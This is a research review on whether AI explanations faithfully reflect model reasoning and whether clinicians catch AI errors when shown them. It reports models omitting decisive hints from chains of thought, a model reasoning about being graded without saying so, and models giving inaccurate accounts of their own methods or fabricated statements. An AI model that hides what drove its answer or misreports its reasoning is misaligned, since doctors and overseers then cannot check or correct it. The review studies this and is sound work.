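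The rate depends heavily on the scoring method. In a companion paper, Young (2026) scored the same cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the professor's hint, a method that began with a keyword search gave a rate of 97%, while a language model judging whether the answer depended on the hint gave 54%. The two methods differ in how they score a chain of thought that mentions the professor in passing and then presents its conclusion as independent.

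Reviewers usually read a model's final answer and not the thousands of words of reasoning before it. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers, so a doctor using that model would get an explanation that left out the decisive influence. Many companies also show users only a summary of the chain of thought.

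Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models available in December 2025, including commercial ones. The models mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of cases. GPT-5.2 mentioned it in 2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5%. But Mehta counted every question, including those where the hint had no effect on the answer, so these figures aren't comparable with Young's.

Telling the models that researchers were monitoring them made no significant difference. Telling them to look for hints made them mention every one, but they also reported hints in 68% of questions that had none. When Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, the models answered yes 99% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had chosen not to report it. This inference is weak because the models could look back at the question, and they tend to report hints when asked about them.

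The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 reasoned at significant rates about being graded, and that this reasoning was "not always verbalized".

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be faithful in what it includes. A few paragraphs can't describe the enormous number of calculations a language model performs at once. Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases, and then ran other tests on those same cases.

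In one test, researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer stayed the same, the reasoning had apparently made no difference. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, so some of those chains of thought had contributed to the answer even though they didn't mention the hint. In another test, the researchers altered the model's parameters to make it "unlearn" single steps of its reasoning. For one model, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test. They also found that a hint could change the answer by altering the reasoning, even when the text didn't mention the hint.

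*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that the hint often pushes the reasoning in one direction as the model writes it, and that mentioning the hint would not help the model reach an answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question. With 16 attempts, one model had a roughly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped with hints in hidden tags or visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava take the improvement as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But if each chain of thought had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 of them would be enough to reach 90%, and a reviewer who read just one would usually find no mention.

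Whether a model needs its written steps also matters. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considers complete faithfulness a higher bar than most safety work requires. It recommends thinking of the chain of thought ("CoT") as a scratchpad that helps a model with long or complicated tasks. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* supports this view with tests of 11 models, which often followed simple hints without mentioning them but rarely did so when using the hint required a calculation. A model can copy a professor's answer from a hint without writing anything down, but a long calculation is harder to do that way.

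### How a model adds 36 and 59

Some researchers look inside the model instead of comparing its answers. In March 2025, Anthropic published an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, adds 36 and 59. The researchers traced which internal patterns of activity influenced which others as the model produced its answer.

Researchers found that the model added the two numbers by two routes in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

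When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The model had learned to explain addition from text written by people, but it had learned to do addition separately, by getting sums right in training. Its training didn't require the explanation to match the method it used.

The explanation is unfaithful, but it is also a perfectly good proof that 36 + 59 = 95.

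### Does it matter for a single decision?

Fok and Weld would consider this a good explanation, since they hold that explanations help with a decision only if they make the answer easier to verify. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account that people often solve a problem by quick intuition and work out a justification afterwards. The justification doesn't describe how they found the answer, but a colleague can still use it to check the answer.

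They don't apply this to audits, and they accept that faithful explanations may also help users learn over many decisions what a system can do.

Suppose a system is asked whether 2,021 is prime. It says no, because 43 × 47 = 2,021. The system actually got its answer from the file's name, which contained the word "composite", and found the factors only afterwards. A mathematician who multiplies 43 by 47 knows that the answer is right, and knowing about the file name would add nothing to the proof. If the next file contained a prime but also had "composite" in its name, the system couldn't produce factors that passed the same check. Fok and Weld are therefore right about this case.

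Someone deciding whether to buy the system would still need to know whether its explanation describes what it did. The system might get every answer right in a test with labelled files and then fail on files without labels. The mathematician's check would reveal any false factors, but not how often the system would be useful.

The argument is weaker when the explanation supports an answer without proving it. Suppose a family doctor refers a patient with a painful, swollen toe to a hospital and writes "probably gout" in the letter. The hospital's AI system reads the letter and test results and also diagnoses gout. Its explanation mentions the sudden pain, the redness and high uric acid. All of this is true and typical of gout, but an infected joint can look much the same.

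The hospital doctor now has two opinions that agree. Suppose the choice is between gout and an infection, and the two are equally common in such patients. The family doctor is right in 70% of cases and the system in 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%, so when they agree, they are right 56 times out of 62, or about 90% of the time. But if the system just followed the family doctor's letter, the chance that they are right is still 70%. A faithful explanation would have mentioned the letter, and the hospital doctor would have known to order another test.

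Faithfulness matters to this single decision. By Fok and Weld's standard, a reviewer who can't verify an answer should rely on whoever is more likely to be right. To estimate who that is, the hospital doctor needs to know whether the system based its answer on the test results or on a colleague's guess. Faithfulness is irrelevant only if the explanation establishes the answer by itself, as the two factors do, and most explanations in medicine and lending don't.

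The hint experiments suggest this kind of repetition could be hard to spot. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with hints. It mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. If a medical system behaved the same way, it would rarely mention the letter when the family doctor was right, so its correct diagnoses would look more independent than they were.

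People who contest a decision need faithful explanations too. If a lender cites an unpaid debt but its system actually relied on the postcode, a loan applicant might spend a month disproving the debt and then be refused again. Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can also hide how a system fails, which makes its faults harder to find and fix.

### Can people make use of a faithful explanation?

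If faithful explanations help people predict what a system will do, more accurate explanations should lead to better predictions. Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (March 2026). They showed 200 people with university degrees a series of wavy lines. A simulated AI put each line in class A or class B depending on whether one short section contained a peak or a valley. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere made that section hard to find, but a heatmap marked it.

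For a quarter of the participants, the heatmap covered exactly the right section. For the others, the researchers moved it sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that section. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

| Heatmap accuracy | Correct predictions | Participants who could describe the AI's rule |
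|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70% accuracy than at 100%, but reducing accuracy further to 55% made no meaningful difference. The experiment was too small to show whether 85% was worse than 100%. Baer and colleagues think there may be a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which an explanation stops being useful for prediction. If so, improving a method from 55% to 70% may not help its users.

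Even a perfectly accurate heatmap, which showed people where to look but not what to look for, helped only some of them. Of the 51 people who saw it, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many of the others did little better than guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule the AI used.

People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the two groups with the least accurate heatmaps, about four in ten agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though their predictions were close to chance.

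Baer and colleagues chose an abstract task so that participants couldn't use prior knowledge. A radiologist would have an advantage over these participants, because they can use their knowledge of anatomy to recognize that a heatmap is in the wrong place. The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so the experiment couldn't test whether the people who understood it would notice one.

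## Do professionals catch the AI's errors when it explains itself?

Experiments with working professionals, mostly doctors, have used AI systems that make mistakes. Explanations made the professionals more accurate in some experiments and made no difference in others. As in the experiments with lay people, overall accuracy alone doesn't show whether an explanation helped anyone catch errors.

### Heatmaps that gave the fault away

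*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians would reject an AI's diagnosis when a heatmap showed that it had relied on the wrong part of an X-ray. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each reviewed up to nine cases of acute respiratory failure online. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways.

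Clinicians saw the first two cases without AI. In the next six, they also saw an AI's estimates, which came from an ordinary model in three cases and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, that model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

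Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy then changed as follows:

| | AI's estimates alone | Estimates and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased models, but that gain could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the heatmaps' effect runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. They may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than with no AI. The Hospitalist reports that most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have.

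Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, had expected clinicians to notice such obvious faults. But a heatmap over the spine doesn't show that the patient's lungs are clear, so the clinicians still had to make the diagnosis themselves. They were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and the survey involved no real patients. Specialists who read X-rays all day might have learned more from the heatmaps.

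### Two studies of melanoma

Explanations in a specialist's own terms should be easier to use than a heatmap. A group at the German Cancer Research Center built a system that gives such explanations when telling melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. It looks for features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge, and outlines each one on a magnified photograph. The first version diagnosed melanoma whenever it found at least two melanoma features, so the features it showed were the basis of the diagnosis.

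The group tested the system twice. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) found that adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's diagnosis alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) found a small improvement. Each accuracy figure below is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that people (or the AI) identified correctly.

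| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 116 clinicians | 76 dermatologists |
| AI by itself | 81% | 86.5% |
| Clinicians with the AI's diagnosis | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Clinicians with diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Did better with the explanation | 52 | 34 |
| Did worse with the explanation | 34 | 20 |
| No change | 30 | 22 |

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the better result in 2025. The AI was more accurate, and it showed only the feature it was most confident about, whereas the earlier version showed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones. The dermatologists also only had to diagnose, while those in 2024 had to rate their confidence and trust for every image as well.

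These are reasonable guesses, but the difference between the studies may be due to chance. The gains were 0.9 and 2.8 points, and two studies of this size could easily differ by that much. The larger gain is also small in practice, because each dermatologist saw 16 images and 2.8 points is less than half an image.

In both studies, people saw the images first with the AI's diagnosis and later with the explanation, so some of the gain may come from a second look. The researchers reply that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen.

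The 2024 study also counted how often clinicians agreed with the AI when it was wrong. They did so 63% of the time when they saw only its diagnosis and 67.9% when they also saw its reasons. The increase wasn't statistically significant, but agreement should have fallen if the reasons had helped clinicians catch errors. The explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI by 18%. Clinicians trusted the AI just as much when it indicated it was uncertain.

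In 2025, eye trackers showed that the dermatologists looked at an average of 16.7 points per image when they agreed with the explained diagnosis and 22.7 when they disagreed. They looked most closely at cases they already doubted, like the HIV clinician who opened explanations only after a disagreement.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The largest benefit so far comes from an experiment with a language model. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years in medicine. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a brief description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The cases came from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but without the quiz's multiple-choice answers, so the radiologists had to type a diagnosis,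 with no time limit.

The researchers assigned the radiologists at random to four groups. One worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model first released in 2023, in one of three formats:

| Advice | Radiologists | AI right by itself | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses, likeliest first, each with a short justification | 30 | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points |
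| Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. It also beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists recognise and correct the AI's errors.

Their own figures for how often the radiologists followed the AI only partly support this. The ranges below cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations.

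| Advice | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were much better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than those who saw the list. They were no better at this than those who saw only a diagnosis, though they accepted correct ones slightly more often. They also didn't seem to judge the AI by the quality of its reasoning. When its diagnosis was correct, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was also correct and 94.0% if it wasn't.

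The number of wrong diagnoses is also small. GPT-4 was wrong about four patients when it reasoned step by step, five when it gave only a diagnosis and seven when it gave a list. These weren't all the same patients, so some groups may have seen more convincing errors than others.

Asking the model to reason also made it more accurate, which complicates the comparison further. Getting one more patient out of 20 right is worth up to 5 points to a radiologist who follows the advice, whether or not the explanation is any use. The researchers tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step group still came out ahead. They then looked only at patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong, in both diagnosis and explanation. On those, the radiologists' accuracy was as follows:

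| Advice | Accuracy on comparable cases |
|---|---|
| None | 77.6% |
| Bare diagnosis | 89.6% |
| List of five | 95.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 94.0% |

Here step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, and the list did slightly better. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this analysis leaves out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. It also has fewer cases, which makes an effect harder to detect. Still, it is the fairest comparison of the formats, and it suggests that much of step-by-step reasoning's overall advantage came from a more accurate AI.

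When the researchers adjusted for how long people took and how much they read and wrote, the gain over no AI also fell, from 12.2 points to 4.6, but remained statistically significant. When they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, the advantage over a bare diagnosis was no longer significant at the usual level.

The poor result for the list is surprising, since a good explanation should help a reviewer who has another diagnosis in mind. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that radiologists who see five named options assume the list is complete and stop looking for a sixth. They cite older research in which people shown a diagram of possible faults failed to notice that some were missing. Also, a radiologist who reads a short argument for each of five diseases may still not learn which finding would rule out the AI's first choice.

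None of the groups did as well as GPT-4 alone. By the formula for when review helps, this means the radiologists lost more by changing right diagnoses than they gained by correcting wrong ones. They also rated the three formats about equally helpful, so asking which they preferred wouldn't have revealed any difference.

### Experienced doctors and everyone else

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) describes the skin study mentioned earlier, in which fluent explanations convinced people of wrong diagnoses. In the study, 623 members of the public each classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. People saw its answer and confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heatmap, similar images, or a rationale from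 a language model.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The rationale had the largest effect in both directions: people gained 13.4 points when the AI was right and lost 21.1 when it was wrong. If people respond as they did here, the rationale helps on average whenever the AI is right more than about 61% of the time. With an AI that was right 83% of the time, people gained 7.7 points on average, more than with any other explanation.

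The language model wrote its rationales after a separate image-recognition model had made the diagnosis, so they supported that diagnosis, whether or not it was correct. In one case the image model mistook an unusual mole for melanoma. The language model's rationale was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which is a standard warning sign of melanoma but also true of many harmless moles. The researchers add that their instructions to the language model may have made it sound more confident.

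In a harder task, 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, had to name up to three possible skin diseases for each of 12 photographs. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% of the time with it. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that physicians did best with the AI's prediction and no explanation. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with a rationale, but this difference could be due to chance. With rationales, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI.

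When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that experienced physicians resist bad advice, but the evidence is weak because accuracy started at 11.5% and could not fall much further. For example, a physician who would have wrongly guessed that a rash was eczema might accept the AI's wrong suggestion of psoriasis. The AI would have misled the physician, but the physician's accuracy would stay the same.

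The researchers therefore gave the same task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as "deferential" if those participants were right only when the AI was right, and found more of them among the students than among the physicians. Lead author Xuhai Xu, quoted by Columbia DBMI, says the likely reason is that an expert can compare an explanation with what they already know, but a beginner may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

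That is plausible, but the measure of deference works poorly on such a hard task. Someone who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of misjudging both of two cases the AI got wrong, and so would usually count as deferential. The measure therefore partly reflects lack of skill, so it isn't surprising that the people it classed as deferential had also done worse before they saw any advice.

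In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 novice medical students correct explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations made the students significantly less accurate, while the correct ones didn't significantly improve their accuracy. After a misleading explanation, the students' confidence was not a reliable guide to whether their answers were right.

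### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Half gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change their mind. The other half saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered each case with the AI hidden, so everyone decided twice.

Whether people saw the AI's diagnosis before or after making their own made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. But seeing the AI's first raised the share of people who deferred to it by an average of 8 percentage points among the public, and by 19 points among physicians who read rationales. The researchers recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before the AI shows its own.

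The 19-point increase among physicians is weaker evidence than it appears, because it amounts to three or four people. The study split 153 physicians among eight combinations of explanation and order, or about 19 in each. The increase among the public wasn't significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

Making doctors answer first also has a drawback. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic programs in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Both findings could be true, because people who have already made up their minds are harder to influence, which helps them resist wrong advice but also makes them less likely to take correct advice. The better order would then depend on how accurate the AI is and how much harm its errors do.

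### Planted errors and traffic lights

Physicians who know how language models fail might catch more of their errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using such models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and ordinary medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

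Experts scored the physicians' answers, including their reasons and proposed next steps, without knowing who had received the errors. Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT's advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

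The trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point loss is hard to interpret. A physician who receives the right answer to six cases will outscore one who receives it for three, even if the second physician catches every planted error. The loss therefore combines the harm done by wrong advice with the lack of help from right advice. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training made physicians more careful. It also didn't compare advice with and without reasons.

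*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a second trial. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half of them also saw two accuracy cues. One was ChatGPT's general score on a medical benchmark. The other was a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

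Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Unlike a rationale, the case-specific cue gives the reviewer a second opinion on whether the answer is right. That fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that new information helped AI judges but rewording a justification didn't. The trial can't show how much each cue contributed, because every physician in the treatment group saw both.

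The cues may also work less well in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors by hand, so the other three models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. Real errors often come from cases that are hard for every model, or from gaps in the medical literature they were all trained on, and the light will be green if all four models make the same mistake.

### Fabricated statements and scrambled reasons

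Doctors also miss errors in the text itself. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians read medical information written by GPT-4o during simulated consultations. They found only 15.8% of its fabricated statements, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when more was at stake for the patient. Experienced doctors might do better, and missing a false statement doesn't always lead to the wrong treatment. But if the AI justifies a diagnosis with a fabricated laboratory result, a reviewer who accepts that result can't use it to check the diagnosis.

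Ashoo, a physician, divides checking into finding out whether the cited sources exist, whether the AI has interpreted them correctly, and whether its conclusion follows and suits the patient. Checking that the sources exist is quick, but checking the conclusion can mean reconstructing the whole argument. Ashoo notes that few studies have measured how well physicians check the conclusion when every citation is accurate.

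A small experiment on insulin took the opposite approach and gave doctors false reasons for sensible advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. The system can display the ten factors that did most to raise or lower the dose, such as the previous day's blood glucose after lunch. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the system's dose, and then with its explanation as well, with at least a week between rounds. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

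| | Average error | Confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| With the system's dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| With dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

The explanation didn't improve accuracy significantly over the dose alone. Most of the benefit went to the four junior clinicians, who had one to three years of experience. (The "senior" clinicians had only a few years more.)

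The researchers then shuffled the explanations for ten cases without telling the clinicians, so that each factor appeared with another factor's effect. The system's benefit shrank and in some cases became a loss, especially for the juniors. So clinicians do read explanations of this kind, and false ones can make useful advice less helpful. But the researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so part of the drop may reflect clinicians who kept a good dose but felt less sure of it. They would have good reason to feel less sure after seeing that high blood glucose had supposedly lowered the insulin dose.

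Specialists reviewed early versions of the real explanations, and He and colleagues then constrained the explanation method to agree with medical knowledge. Afterward, the system's top ten factors included 81% of those the specialists considered most important, up from 59%. But the constraints applied only to the explanations, not to the model that calculated the dose. If that model had learned something medically absurd, the constraints could hide it from the doctors who were supposed to catch it.

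### Screening proposals for new inventions

Professionals outside medicine also follow AI advice more when it comes with reasons. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) describes a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 early-stage proposals and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a rationale. Lane (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, adds that the screeners were 72 experts and 156 community members, the proposals addressed unequal access to health care around the world, and the AI was GPT-4.

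Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Rationales strengthened this tendency, and the more persuasive ones had more effect. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the experiment, found that rationales swayed subjective judgements among screeners at every level of expertise.

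It is harder to say whether the screeners made worse decisions. A tumour is either malignant or not, but nobody knows which of 48 ideas would have succeeded, so agreement with the AI can't count as overreliance in the strict sense. Rejections are a particular concern because a good proposal that screeners reject gets no second look, whereas someone may notice a wrongly approved one at the next stage.

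### Why the results differ

The results are more consistent on catching errors than on overall accuracy. None of these experiments clearly shows that professionals catch more of an AI's mistakes when it explains its answer than when it gives only the answer. Where explanations did raise accuracy, people may have accepted more of the AI's correct answers, or the AI itself may have been more accurate.

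The task accounts for some of the remaining differences. A biased model could greatly reduce the accuracy of clinicians who were right 73% of the time alone, but physicians who were right 11.5% of the time could hardly become less accurate. Tasks also differ in what a reviewer can check. A dermatologist can look for black dots at the edge of a mole, but a heatmap offers nothing similar to test.

The studies also tested different kinds of errors. Jabbour and colleagues used models with a consistent bias, the trials in Pakistan used errors written by researchers, and the radiologists saw mistakes that GPT-4 made on its own. A doctor is more likely to notice a planted error in an easy case than a natural one in a hard case.

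Findings on expertise are mixed. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of examining magnified skin gained slightly more from explanations, while those who rarely did it tended to do best with the AI's diagnosis alone. The 2025 study found no such link, but it measured years in the profession rather than how often people used the technique. For insulin decisions, junior clinicians gained most from good explanations and lost most from scrambled ones. Most of these findings fit the idea that beginners have more to gain from any good advice but lack the knowledge to test it. The innovation screeners are an exception, perhaps because even experts have few facts they can use to test a rationale about an untried idea.

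The order in which clinicians judged cases and saw the AI's advice may have mattered more than the researchers intended. In the insulin study and the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians had already judged every case without the AI in an earlier round, which may have protected them from wrong advice. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, by contrast, clinicians saw the AI's estimates along with each new patient.

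To separate these influences, researchers would have to give similar experts the same cases and the same AI answers, some right and some wrong, and vary only the explanation. They would also need many more judgements of wrong answers. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of an AI's mistakes without an explanation and 50% with one, which would be a valuable improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, an experiment would need about 385 judgements of wrong answers in each group, and more if some reviewers are consistently better than others. The 23 radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning each judged four wrong diagnoses, for a total of 92 judgements.

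## Is there time to check the explanation before acting?

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people's criticism of a machine can be correct and still come too late. Wiener was replying to the common belief that people can always step in and correct a machine because they built it. The argument has five steps:

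1. Within a limited range of tasks, machines act much faster than people.
2. People may be able to understand any machine they build, but this may take them longer than the machine takes to finish its task.
3. Their criticism may therefore be "ineffective until long after it is relevant".
4. A way to stop the machine doesn't solve the problem, because people also need to know when to use it.
5. If they can't intervene before a fast and irreversible action is over, they had better make sure beforehand that the machine's purpose is the one they really want.

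A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. Wiener compares people in this position to patients with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who fall over because they can't sense the position of their limbs. Delay can also cause harm when the machine is slow. In another of Wiener's examples, a factory makes as many bottles as it can, and the owner goes bankrupt after finding out six months late that nobody is buying them.

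The second step is the weakest when applied to expert review. Wiener wrote about understanding how a machine works, but a reviewer often needs only to check its answer. Some explanations make checking the answer much quicker than finding it. The mathematician who multiplied 43 by 47 didn't have to understand the system that found the factors. Wiener's conclusion still holds if even the shortest check takes too long.

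### Two conditions for checking in time

Depending on how long the check takes and how soon someone must act, there are three possibilities:

- **The reviewer can check before acting.** A loan officer who has a week to answer an applicant can compare the debts in the explanation with the credit file.
- **The reviewer can check only afterwards.** The Copenhagen dispatcher has to act while the caller is on the line. A colleague can study the recording the next day, which may help a later caller.
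- **No check comes in time to be useful.** Suppose engineers need a year to work out why a system misjudged certain patients, but the hospital replaces the system after six months.

Checking before acting requires two things. The checking time must be shorter than the time left before the deadline, and there must be enough reviewers for all the cases:

cases per hour × checking time in hours ≤ number of reviewers

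Suppose a hospital ward gets five alerts an hour. If each takes 6 minutes to check, the alerts occupy half of one clinician's time. If each takes 15 minutes, the clinician can check only four an hour, so after a 12-hour shift 12 alerts are waiting, and a new one will wait three hours.

Barely meeting the second condition is also a problem, because alerts don't arrive at regular intervals. The table assumes that they arrive at random and that one clinician checks them in order and does nothing else.

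| Checking time | Share of the clinician's time | Average wait before a check starts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 83% | 25 minutes |
| 11 minutes | 92% | 1 hour |
| 15 minutes | 125% | Keeps growing |

An explanation that takes five minutes longer to check can therefore delay the average decision by about an hour. A test with one clinician and one patient would measure only the extra five minutes.

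Some real tasks take even longer. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) presents a model that analyses CT scans and drafts reports on them. In the developers' own test, radiologists reported spending an average of 26 minutes on a scan and its report without the model and 13 minutes with it. They said they had reviewed each scan carefully themselves, so they may have saved time mainly on writing. If the hospital then sends twice as many scans, the radiologist will have no more spare time than before.

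### The FDA's test

US regulators now consider time when judging whether a doctor can check software's advice. Since 2016, US law has exempted software that advises health professionals from the rules for medical devices if it meets four criteria. The first three are that the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a professional's decision by offering recommendations. Under Criterion 4, the developer must intend the professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations" and not rely primarily on them.

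The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) describes how developers can meet Criterion 4. They should identify the software's inputs, explain in plain language how they built and tested it, and point out anything missing from the patient's record. But the FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis of the advice.

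The guidance, which is not legally binding, pairs similar products. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for one product in each pair. The other fails Criterion 4, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials.

| Device rules not enforced | Fails Criterion 4 |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease or stroke | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
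| Recommends a type of care for chronic back pain | Recommends care for sudden back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements |

Software that fails can still be sold, but the FDA regulates it as a medical device, so the developer may have to meet the agency's requirements first.

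The main objection is that the FDA doesn't define "time-critical". The law firm Covington points out that the 2022 guidance, which placed the time limit under Criterion 3, also left this question open. Critics said then that the law contained no such limit. The FDA moved the limit to Criterion 4 but kept the policy. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) warns that the term could cover many health care settings. That seems possible, because the FDA's own examples of time-critical software include one that uses daily heart rate and blood pressure to predict whether a heart failure patient will need hospital care, even though that need may be days away.

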